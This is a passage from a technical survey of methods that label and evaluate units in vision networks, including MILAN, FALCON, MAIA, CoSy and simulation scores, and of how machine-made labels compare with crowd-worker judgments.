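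A captioning model takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, each with a mask that shows where the response is in the top 1 per cent, and writes a short description of what the highlighted regions have in common. Ordinary captioning datasets describe whole scenes one at a time, so the researchers collected a new one by asking crowd workers to describe such sets of regions for about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three workers described each unit, and the researchers trained the model on the roughly 60,000 descriptions.

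A captioner tends to prefer safe, general phrases. To counter this, the researchers trained a second model on the descriptions alone, which estimates how common a description *d* is for any unit. MILAN generates 50 candidates for the unit's example set *E* and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.03, and their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. On the captioner's probabilities alone, "animals" ranks first. With the correction, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" −1.66, so the specific phrase ranks slightly higher. A λ of 1 would make the gap much wider, but the researchers found that the full correction produces clumsy English because it also penalises common words such as "the".

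The reweighting brought MILAN's descriptions closer to human ones on all four networks tested. MILAN still made errors, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes, using vague phrases like "similar color patterns", and describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. It also left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

MILAN's main restriction is its dependence on one collection of human descriptions. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) notes that this limits MILAN on tasks outside that dataset. *DeViL* (2023), a different model trained on the same data, decodes a network's features directly into language. It scored only slightly higher for similarity to the human descriptions, at 0.382 compared with 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for an ordinary captioning system.

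### Contrast with weak images

All the labelling methods so far choose words from what the images that activate a unit strongly have in common, which can include irrelevant things. For the feather unit described earlier, these images all contain birds, beaks and sky. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, which crops the strongly activating images and uses CLIP to match the crops with captions from LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. FALCON scores the words in these captions and keeps the best as candidates. It then uses images that activate the unit only weakly to eliminate spurious words. If photographs with plenty of blue sky barely activate the feather unit, FALCON drops "sky".

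FALCON outputs a short list of words rather than a sentence. It also filters for "explainable" units, so unlike CLIP-Dissect it can leave a unit unlabelled. Kalibhat and colleagues report that individual units could explain less than 20 per cent of the representation space in the models they studied, and that groups of units were easier to explain. By comparison, 70 to 78 per cent of units pass CLIP-Dissect's cutoff, though the filters and networks differ.

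This kind of contrast works only if the probe set contains the right counterexamples. The set has many photographs of sky without birds but very few of birds without feathers, so "bird" is hard to rule out.

Describe-and-Dissect, a 2024 method from Weng's research group, labels units without a fixed word list or human descriptions of units. A captioning model describes each of the images that activate the unit most strongly, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate concepts. A text-to-image model then generates new images of each candidate, and the program runs them through the network. The label is the candidate whose images activate the unit most strongly.

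### MAIA and labels from experiments

Describe-and-Dissect follows a fixed procedure, whereas MAIA lets a vision-language model plan its own experiments with a set of tools. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* and originally ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4V. The model receives a description of the tools and a task, such as labelling one particular channel, and returns a longer description of the unit and a short label.

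MAIA works in rounds. It writes a short Python program, the researchers' code runs it, and the results go back to the model, which then writes the next program. The tools can

- return the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most,
- generate an image from a text prompt,
- edit an existing image according to an instruction,
- measure the unit's activation on any image and highlight where the response is strongest.

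In a typical run, the model forms a guess from the images that activate the unit most, then tests it. In one case, MAIA generated images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to test whether the unit responded to the tie in both settings. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. For the feather unit, it could generate a feather duster and a plucked chicken to test whether the unit responds to feathers or to birds.

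A model that has formed a guess may interpret later results as support for that guess. To limit this, MAIA can send images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments and describes only the images it receives. This helps only partly. Rott Shaham and colleagues still list confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images among the common errors, and they say that MAIA needs human supervision.

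MAIA's tools also cause errors. The image editor often failed to remove an object, so the researchers told MAIA to use replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. Labels became more accurate when a stronger image generator, DALL-E 3, replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, and less accurate when MAIA had only the top images or only generated images.

A separate experiment suggests that the testing matters more than the model's skill at looking at pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own type of background. In the test images, the backgrounds were swapped. Different methods then chose, from 50 informative units, those that seemed to respond to the dog and not the background, and a new classifier used only the chosen units:

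| How the units were chosen | Units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (original model) | 512 | 73.1% |
| All 50 candidates | 50 | 77.9% |
| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V on fixed top images | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | 83.7% |

GPT-4V did worse than MILAN's much smaller captioner when it had only fixed images, but MAIA, a system built on GPT-4V that can edit images, did best. This is expected, because breed and background go together in the data the top images come from, and only an edited image can separate them. The result comes from one small network and 50 units, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

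### Newer agents

MAIA's design doesn't depend on a particular model, and later systems have replaced GPT-4V. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), uses more recent models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones, whereas MAIA at first had to put all its code into a single function. SAIA looks for the visual attributes that a classifier relies on, checks whether its conclusion matches the classifier's behaviour, and starts another round of experiments if it doesn't.

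*AnyBottle* (2026) applies a MAIA-style agent to the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder. The agent runs on local vision-language models with limited memory for text, so its instructions are short and recommend small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time. After 25 rounds, the program tells the agent to conclude. The use of local models is a notable change because Rott Shaham and colleagues found that freely available models performed far worse than GPT-4V in the same role.

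The amount of computation remains an obstacle to scoring whole networks this way. A dictionary of 10,000 directions could take 250,000 rounds of model output and image generation, at up to 25 rounds per unit. CLIP-Dissect calculates its image and word vectors once and can then label thousands of units in minutes. A researcher might sensibly use CLIP-Dissect for all units and an agent for the few that matter most.

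### Several descriptions for one unit

A single label cannot fully describe a polysemantic unit, even if the label is correct. "Car" is true of the car-and-cat channel but covers only half of its strong responses. Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels, forming every pair from the 100 best single words for a unit and scoring each pair with CLIP. They call the results promising but the search slow and inconsistent.

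Free text can describe a mixture of concepts more easily, if the method notices the mixture. MAIA's tests included artificial units built to respond to either of two unrelated concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others that respond to a dog only when there is a leash. An agent has some chance of finding the second concept because it can follow up an unexpected activation. A captioner that looks for what all the regions share tends to miss it, as MILAN did when it left out the cupcakes.

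A more direct solution is to sort the images into groups before describing them. PRISM, a 2025 method for language models, groups the text passages that strongly activate a feature and writes one description per group. The same procedure would work for images, and the number of clearly different descriptions would roughly measure polysemanticity.

A unit may also need different descriptions at different activation strengths. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of activations for some of the most interpretable units. The labels usually fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but at 1 and 5 per cent many images were only loosely related to them. Colour labels still fitted better than object labels. Part of the reason is that a probe set contains few images of any one object. A method called Clustered Compositional Explanations (2023) divides a unit's activations into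 ranges and finds a separate combination of concepts for each.

### Fit between label and unit

The methods differ in what they offer as a score:

| Method | Source of the words | Number that comes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's concept list | IoU of the best concept; unique detectors for a layer |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any word list | SoftWPMI of the best word |
| MILAN | Captioner trained on human descriptions | Weighted mutual information of the chosen phrase |
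| FALCON | Captions from a large dataset | Scores of the words; whether the unit passes the filter |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions condensed by a language model | How strongly pictures of the label activate the unit |
| MAIA | Vision-language model after experiments | None |

All these numbers measure how well certain words fit a unit, not how easy the unit is to understand. A unit that is easy to understand can fit the words poorly, and one that is hard to understand can fit them well.

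A unit can fit its label well and also respond to something the label doesn't name. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet channel that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Each was among the two best matches in its network. They describe such channels as generalisations of a concept, but someone given only the best label would not expect the channel to respond to the second kind of object.

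A unit can also be easy to understand even though no available word fits it well. The list may lack the right word, or CLIP may not have learned the subject, as Oikarinen and Weng expect with astronomical images. An astronomer could find such a unit obvious, and its low score would then come from a gap in the labelling system, not from the unit.

With CLIP-Dissect, a unit's score also depends on the other units in its layer, because the discount is an average over the whole layer. If a layer had 512 identical units that responded only to blue, the product for "blue" would be the same for every unit and so would equal the average, and the logarithm of their ratio would be 0. All the units would fall below the cutoff of 0.16, even though each is as clear as a unit can be. If only one of the 512 responded to blue, its score could be as high as log 512, or 6.2. Anyone comparing scores between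 two sets of units, such as a layer's channels and its dictionary directions, should therefore calculate one discount from a common set of units and use it for both.

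## Machine tests of whether a description is right

A program can check a description by treating it as a prediction. If "dog" is the right label for a unit, the unit should fire on dogs and on nothing else. The program compares this prediction with the unit's recorded activations.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one form. Each evaluation compares two lists, with one entry for each image or, in some evaluations, each small part of an image. The first list holds the unit's activations, and the second holds how well each image or part fits the description, for instance 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The score measures how well the two lists agree. Evaluations also differ in how they obtain the second list, how they measure agreement, and which images they use. The test images should not be the ones that produced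 the description, because a description can fit those by luck.

### A dog unit labelled "poodle" or "animal"

Suppose a test set of 10,000 photographs includes 500 dogs, 50 of them poodles, and 1,500 other animals. A unit has an activation of 1 on every dog and 0 on everything else. The label "poodle" is then too narrow, and "animal" is too broad.

Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description. F1 combines the two:

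$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The last column of the table is the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

| Description | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poodle | 50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Animal | 2,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Precision is the same for "poodle" and "dog", and recall is the same for "animal" and "dog". Only F1 and correlation drop for both errors. (Some papers swap the names precision and recall, because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead of treating the description as a predictor of the unit.)

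Many evaluations check only whether the description fits the unit's top images, which in effect measures recall. Suppose a unit's top 100 images are all dogs, about ten of them poodles, and 1,500 images of cats, horses and other animals leave it inactive. "Animal" fits all of the top images and "poodle" fits about ten, so "animal" scores higher. The test misses the evidence that "animal" is too broad because none of the 1,500 images are among the top 100.

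Adding some random images helps less than one might expect. If the test uses 25 top images and 25 random ones, the random half contains only about four animals that aren't dogs, so the correlation for "animal" is about 0.86 instead of 0.46.

### Units with a known answer

For a classifier's output units, the right description is the class name. The 95 per cent accuracy reported earlier for CLIP-Dissect comes from checking its descriptions against class names. Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on places, using the 267 output units whose class name appears in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of them correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's human-drawn outlines.

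Free text rarely matches a class name exactly, so the researchers also used a sentence encoder to measure how close each description was in meaning to the class name. On the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with its list of 20,000 words, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because Broden lacks ImageNet's class names.

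These tests compare words with words and don't use the activations. They also cover the easiest units, since training ties each output unit to one named class. A method that fails on output units is probably unreliable elsewhere, but success on them doesn't show that the method can describe a polysemantic channel in the middle of the network.

Artificial units are another source of known answers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known rules and tested whether automated methods could work out the rules by trying inputs. The functions take numbers or text, not images. The 140 most like vision units return a high value for words associated with one subject, such as plants and botany. Another 60 respond to either of two subjects. The language model Vicuna-13B computes the responses. It gave an average response of 0.85 to words that people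 had linked to a function's subject and 0.08 to words linked to other subjects, so the functions follow their rules well but not perfectly.

A second language model grades each description in words by picking which of three input-output pairs matches it. Only one pair comes from the function being described. The best method, an agent that ran its own experiments, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour and miss local exceptions. The grading is probably lenient for units with two subjects, because a description that names only one subject can pass when the example belongs to that subject.

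Rott Shaham and colleagues used the same idea for the artificial vision units in MAIA's tests. The label "train" is too narrow for the unit that detects trains or instruments, and "dog" is too broad for the one that detects a dog only when there is also a leash. Because the researchers set the rules, they can identify both errors with certainty, which is impossible for a hidden unit of a trained network. However, they built the artificial units from concepts that have names, and a real channel may not respond to any such concept.

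### Human labels as the prediction

The most direct way to fill in the second list for a hidden unit is to use images that people have already labelled. Network Dissection uses labels for individual pixels and measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU). INVERT, a labelling method from 2023, uses labels for whole images. It picks the concept, or logical combination of concepts, whose images the unit's activation best separates from all others.

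Human labels avoid the errors of a second model, but they can lack even common words. ImageNet, for example, labels dogs by breed, so testing the description "dog" requires a hierarchy such as WordNet, which groups the breeds.

### Simulation with an image-text model

A model such as CLIP can predict a unit's activations from the description alone, without human labels. Researchers call this simulation. The approach comes from work on language models, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) adapted it to vision.

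They used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that judges each pair of image and text separately. This suits the task because one photograph can show a dog, grass and a ball at once, and the three words should not compete. If $E_I(x)$ is the vector of image *x* and $E_T(t)$ the vector of description *t*, the estimated probability that the image shows the concept is

$$\hat p(t\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(a\,E_T(t)\cdot E_I(x)+ab\bigr).$$

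The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to ImageNet's human labels, including broader categories from WordNet, so that the estimates would resemble human judgments. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's real activations. For networks trained on ImageNet, the test used 10,000 images that had not been used to write the descriptions. The image vectors can be reused, so scoring each new description takes little extra computation.

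The table shows the average correlations for channels in the second-to-last layer of three convolutional networks:

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | not tested | not tested | 0.23 | 0.50 |

These numbers are low. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in a channel's activations. However, the test is harder than most labels were designed for, because it covers the whole activation range and the three older methods describe only strong responses.

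Oikarinen and Weng argue that the whole range of a channel's activations matters. They set each ResNet-50 channel to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that activate a channel most, which are the ones CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the channel's total effect. Their method therefore describes a channel as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to all activations. For one channel, it found snowmobiles and skis at the top of the range and dog-like animals lower down. The method scores better in the last column, but its descriptions are longer.

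Correlation doesn't show whether the simulated activations could replace the real ones, so another test puts them into the network. A score of 1 means that the network's outputs stay the same, and 0 means that the simulation does no better than using the channel's average activation. For the last block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02 and the linear explanations scored 0.07. By this standard, all the descriptions leave out most of what a channel does.

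### Simulation with a language model

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* uses a method closer to the original one for language models, and applies it to dictionary directions from vision transformers rather than to convolutional channels. The program divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model describes every patch. A language model, Gemma, writes an explanation of a direction from the captions and activations for five of its top images. Gemma then predicts the activation of each patch in five other top images and five random ones from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

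Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a control on one combination, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the content of the patches.

The mix of top and random images probably favours broad explanations, as it did for "animal". Scoring by patch limits the problem somewhat, because a top image also contains patches that don't activate the direction. Still, the study reports that the most frequent words in its explanations are rather generic, and this sampling is poor at exposing such explanations.

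*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) asks a model whether a description fits each of several examples, and then calculates F1. Some of the examples are held-out ones that activate the feature, and the rest are random negatives. Typically, adding heatmaps of where the model attends raised F1 by about 0.2. Sampling examples this way has the same weakness, although F1 is a sound measure on a representative test set. In the earlier example, "animal" would have an F1 of about 0.93 on equal numbers of dogs and random negatives, compared with 0.40 on the full set.

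### CoSy and images made from the description

*CoSy* tests descriptions that no dataset has labels for. It uses a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, to generate images from the description. It then runs these through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. If the description is right, the generated images should activate the unit more than the control images do.

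CoSy has two measures of this difference. Let $A_1$ be the unit's activations on *m* generated images and $A_0$ its activations on *n* control images. The first measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b].$$

The first score is 0.5 for a random description and 1 for a perfect one. The second, the mean activation difference (MAD), also reflects how much stronger the activations are. It is the average activation for the generated images minus the control average, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

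Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output units, whose classes are known. In GoogLeNet, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.99 and randomly chosen ones 0.48. The other three networks gave similar results. Generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges largely overlapped. CoSy can therefore separate right descriptions from completely wrong ones, at least for objects the generator draws well.

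The researchers then compared three labelling methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
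| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (transformer) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has the highest AUC, or ties for it, on every network except DINO. CLIP-Dissect comes next, and MILAN is far behind. CLIP-Dissect scores better than INVERT on MAD for all four convolutional networks. The gaps between the two methods on those networks are small for a sample of 50 units, so we wouldn't rank one above the other there. A separate test on several layers of ResNet-18 also included FALCON, which scored close to chance, like MILAN. All four methods did worse in earlier layers, especially on MAD.

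MILAN's low scores could be partly due to the image generator, because vague phrases such as "white areas" are hard to turn into a picture. But MILAN also came last on ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 in the simulation test, which doesn't generate images, so its low rank is probably not just a result of how CoSy works.

A more basic problem with CoSy is that it cannot detect when a description is too narrow. Generated images of dogs and of poodles all give the dog unit an activation of 1. With the 10,000 photographs as the control set, and ties counted as half, "dog" and "poodle" both get an AUC of 0.975. If a quarter of the images generated for "animal" show dogs, "animal" gets 0.60. CoSy therefore detects that "animal" is too broad but not that "poodle" is too narrow, while a test on top images does the reverse.

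### Two sanity checks for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into general checks. They start from the correct labels for a unit, such as all the images of dogs. In the missing labels test, a program deletes half the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, it adds random images until the number of labels doubles, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

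They applied both checks to 18 measures, using units from vision and language networks as well as idealised units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the test. The table shows part of the results for real units:

| Measure | Score drops when labels are removed | Score drops when labels are added | Result |
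|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

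Cosine similarity is the only other measure that passes, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change the score considerably. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), the basis of CLIP-Dissect's score, passes only with some settings. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave essentially the same results, which makes the checks more convincing.

The measures that fail do so mostly on units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 images and a description fits those 10 plus 10 others, the extra images lower precision from 100 to 50 per cent, but accuracy only from 100 to 99.9 per cent. Accuracy barely changes because it also counts as correct the 9,980 images that neither activate the unit nor fit the description. In the idealised tests, every measure except recall detected extra labels when the unit fired on more than a tenth of the images.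 Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce directions that fire rarely, so the choice of measure is especially important for them.

When a test uses generated images, the program counts only those images as fitting the description, although some of the control photographs also show the concept. The labels are therefore incomplete, and a measure that responds to missing labels would penalise correct descriptions. CoSy's measures don't respond to missing labels, so they avoid this penalty but can't detect descriptions that are too narrow.

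Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining tests, using generated images to estimate precision and real images, labelled by people or by a model, to estimate recall. Alternatively, a model could label all the images, including the control set.

Both errors are common in practice. If the car-and-cat channel responds equally often to each, the label "car" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. CoSy would score this label highly, and its F1 would be 0.67. The label "sky" for the feather unit has high recall but low precision.

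Passing the checks is necessary but doesn't prove that a measure is good. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how consistently each measure scored the correct description above the wrong ones, using units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision came close to F1 despite failing a check, probably because most of the wrong descriptions named entirely different concepts, not narrower versions of the right one. For hidden units, where wrong descriptions are more likely to be almost right, we would rely on correlation over a full, held-out image set.

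### When the same kind of model writes and grades

Even a good measure can mislead if the same kind of model produces both the description and the prediction. Suppose a captioning model always mistakes feathers for fur. A language model that uses its captions will label the feather unit "fur". If the grader uses captions from the same model, it will correctly predict high activations for images of feathers, and the wrong label will score well. Oikarinen and Weng therefore argue that different models should write and grade the descriptions.

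Their own experiment only partly meets this standard. One SigLIP model helped write the linear explanations, and a larger SigLIP model graded them. On ResNet-50, these explanations had a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for linear explanations based on human labels. The researchers think part of the gap may exist because the two SigLIP models represent concepts similarly. They report that the advantage persisted with a grader from another model family, so shared errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

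In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the same Gemma model writes and grades the descriptions, and both steps use captions from the same captioning model. The shuffled captions in its control don't rule out errors shared by the two steps, because shuffling would also remove the false success of the "fur" label. A small survey is a more independent check, because people viewed the images themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with Gemma's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only two directions and 14 usable images.

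The study also varied the size of the language model. For one autoencoder, the average score was 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model and 0.35 with the best of the larger ones. Since the writer and the grader changed together, it isn't clear which caused the difference. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats agreement between simulated and real activations as a sign that its explanations are reliable, but such agreement can't rule out a shared misunderstanding either.

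A test can also be circular because of its measure or its image generator. INVERT chooses labels by AUC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it in their AUC results. CLIP-Dissect's developers used a form of WPMI both to choose labels and to evaluate them. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, generates images of candidate concepts much as CoSy does. If the generator usually draws pets indoors, LINE could give the label "pet" to a unit that responds to living rooms, and CoSy could then give that label a high score.

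We know of no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how much using the same model to write and grade descriptions of vision features inflates their scores, though one may exist. In a simple experiment, researchers could grade the same descriptions once with the model that wrote them and once with an unrelated model, then compare both sets of scores with human labels for a few hundred images.

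## How machine-made labels compare with human judgments

People who look at the images can catch errors that two models share. Most human studies test whether a given label fits a unit or which labelling method produces the best labels, and very few test whether a unit has a good label at all.

### Raters who see only the top images

In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge phrases describing channels in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The workers saw 15 images with the regions that strongly activated a channel highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted a human-written phrase for 194 of the 256 channels. For those 194, they accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and, in a second round, 91 per cent of the human phrases. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

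MILAN's developers compared the wording of its labels with human descriptions they had collected. Oikarinen and Weng had people rate CLIP-Dissect's labels and used the ratings to set the method's cutoff. In the 2024 study that introduced Describe-and-Dissect, crowd workers compared labels from several methods and chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the strongest older method's.

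The human test of MAIA's descriptions used the artificial units, whose rules are known. Crowd workers chose which of two descriptions was closer to a unit's true rule. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's about 73 per cent of the time, and to a human expert's about 53 per cent. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's about 83 per cent of the time. This test doesn't depend on top images, but it has the limits of artificial units described earlier.

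Raters who see only the images that activate a unit most can choose the wrong label. Suppose a unit responds strongly to golden retrievers on grass and moderately to every other dog. The raters will probably prefer "golden retriever on a lawn" to "dog", although "dog" predicts the unit's activations much better. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues, for networks in general, that labels based on extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss information that a representation carries at other activation levels.

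### Choosing which images to show

The largest attempt to fix this problem is by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*. They asked people which images show the concept named in a unit's label, then correlated the answers with the unit's full range of activations. Correlation is one of the measures that pass the machine sanity checks described earlier.

Having people judge every image for each label is too expensive. The probe set was ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and one judgment of one image cost 0.4 US cents, so three judgments of every image would cost 600 dollars per label.

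A small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 will contain no example of it about five times in six. The researchers therefore sampled some images more often than others. They standardised the unit's activations by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives $\bar a(x)$ for image *x*. They did the same with SigLIP's estimates of whether the image shows the concept, which gives $\bar c(x)$. With *N* images in the probe set, the probability of drawing image *x* is

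$$q(x)=0.8\,\frac{|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|}{\sum_{x'}|\bar a(x')\,\bar c(x')|}+0.2\,\frac{1}{N}.$$

The first term favours images that contribute most to the correlation, typically those that activate the unit strongly and also seem to show the concept. The second gives every image some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, the program weights each answer by $1/(N\,q(x))$, so an image ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The second term also keeps these weights from exceeding 5, so no single answer can dominate the result.

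This method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP detects a channel's concept. The researchers simulated the procedure on all 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50, using ImageNet's labels in place of raters and 180 images per channel. The average error in the correlation fell from 68 to 9 per cent of the true value for the 1,059 channels whose concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly, but stayed at about 27 per cent for the 217 channels whose concepts it barely detects.

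### Correcting for mistaken raters

Raters also make mistakes. To measure how often, the researchers chose ten ResNet-50 channels with fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes as labels and had nine crowd workers judge each of 600 images per channel. The workers' answers differed from ImageNet's labels about 23 per cent of the time, though some of these differences may be due to errors in ImageNet's labels.

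An error rate of 23 per cent makes a rater's marks very unreliable for rare concepts. If that rate applied to every image, one rater going through the whole probe set would correctly mark fewer than 40 of the 50 images that show the concept and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

The researchers therefore treated each answer as evidence rather than fact. Let π be the probability, before anyone answers, that the image shows the concept, and let η be the error rate. If *k* of *m* raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the concept is present as

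$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2k-m}.$$

The starting probability π can be the same for every image (the study used 0.05), or it can be SigLIP's estimate for that image. The table shows how much this choice matters with three raters and an error rate of 23 per cent. The last column is for an image to which SigLIP gives a probability of 0.90:

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | π = 0.05 | π = 0.90 |
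|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

With π = 0.05, a concept that gets two yes votes out of three is still more likely to be absent, because it is rare. With SigLIP's estimate, the image in the third row probably shows the concept even though two of the three raters said it doesn't. Results that use SigLIP's estimates therefore combine human and machine judgment.

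The formula assumes that raters are equally likely to be wrong about every image. Some images are harder to judge than others, but a version with a separate error rate for each image and concept did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate these rates.

In the main study, three raters judged each of 180 images per label, which cost $2,160 for 1,000 labels. Random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 to reach the same accuracy.

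The estimates of accuracy are uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the raters' error rate at only 13 per cent, based on five channels. With two raters and 90 images per label, it estimated that correlations would be off by about 16 per cent using a fixed π and 12 per cent using SigLIP's estimates. The 2026 version uses three times as many ratings but gives larger expected errors, 25 and 20 per cent. Five or ten channels with clear concepts are a small basis for either estimate.

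### Agreement on a label

The main study collected 540,000 judgments of whether an image fits a label, so there is a lot of evidence on this question. But the raters often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Raters and labels | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Three of the researchers, ten channels with clear concepts | 0.77 |
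| Crowd workers, the same ten channels | 0.40 |
| Crowd workers, machine-made labels for ResNet-50 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers, machine-made labels for a vision transformer | 0.19 |

The first two rows suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the raters rather than the images. Careful raters can agree well when the concept is clear. The drop to 0.27 and 0.19 probably also reflects the labels, some of which are too vague to judge images against. For instance, MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", and raters can't clearly judge whether an image fits that label.

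The labels scored low even with the best method, whose average correlation was 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on the transformer, with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities. Rater errors probably lower these figures, but some units are also hard to label. One ResNet-50 channel responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can predict it well. Several transformer neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

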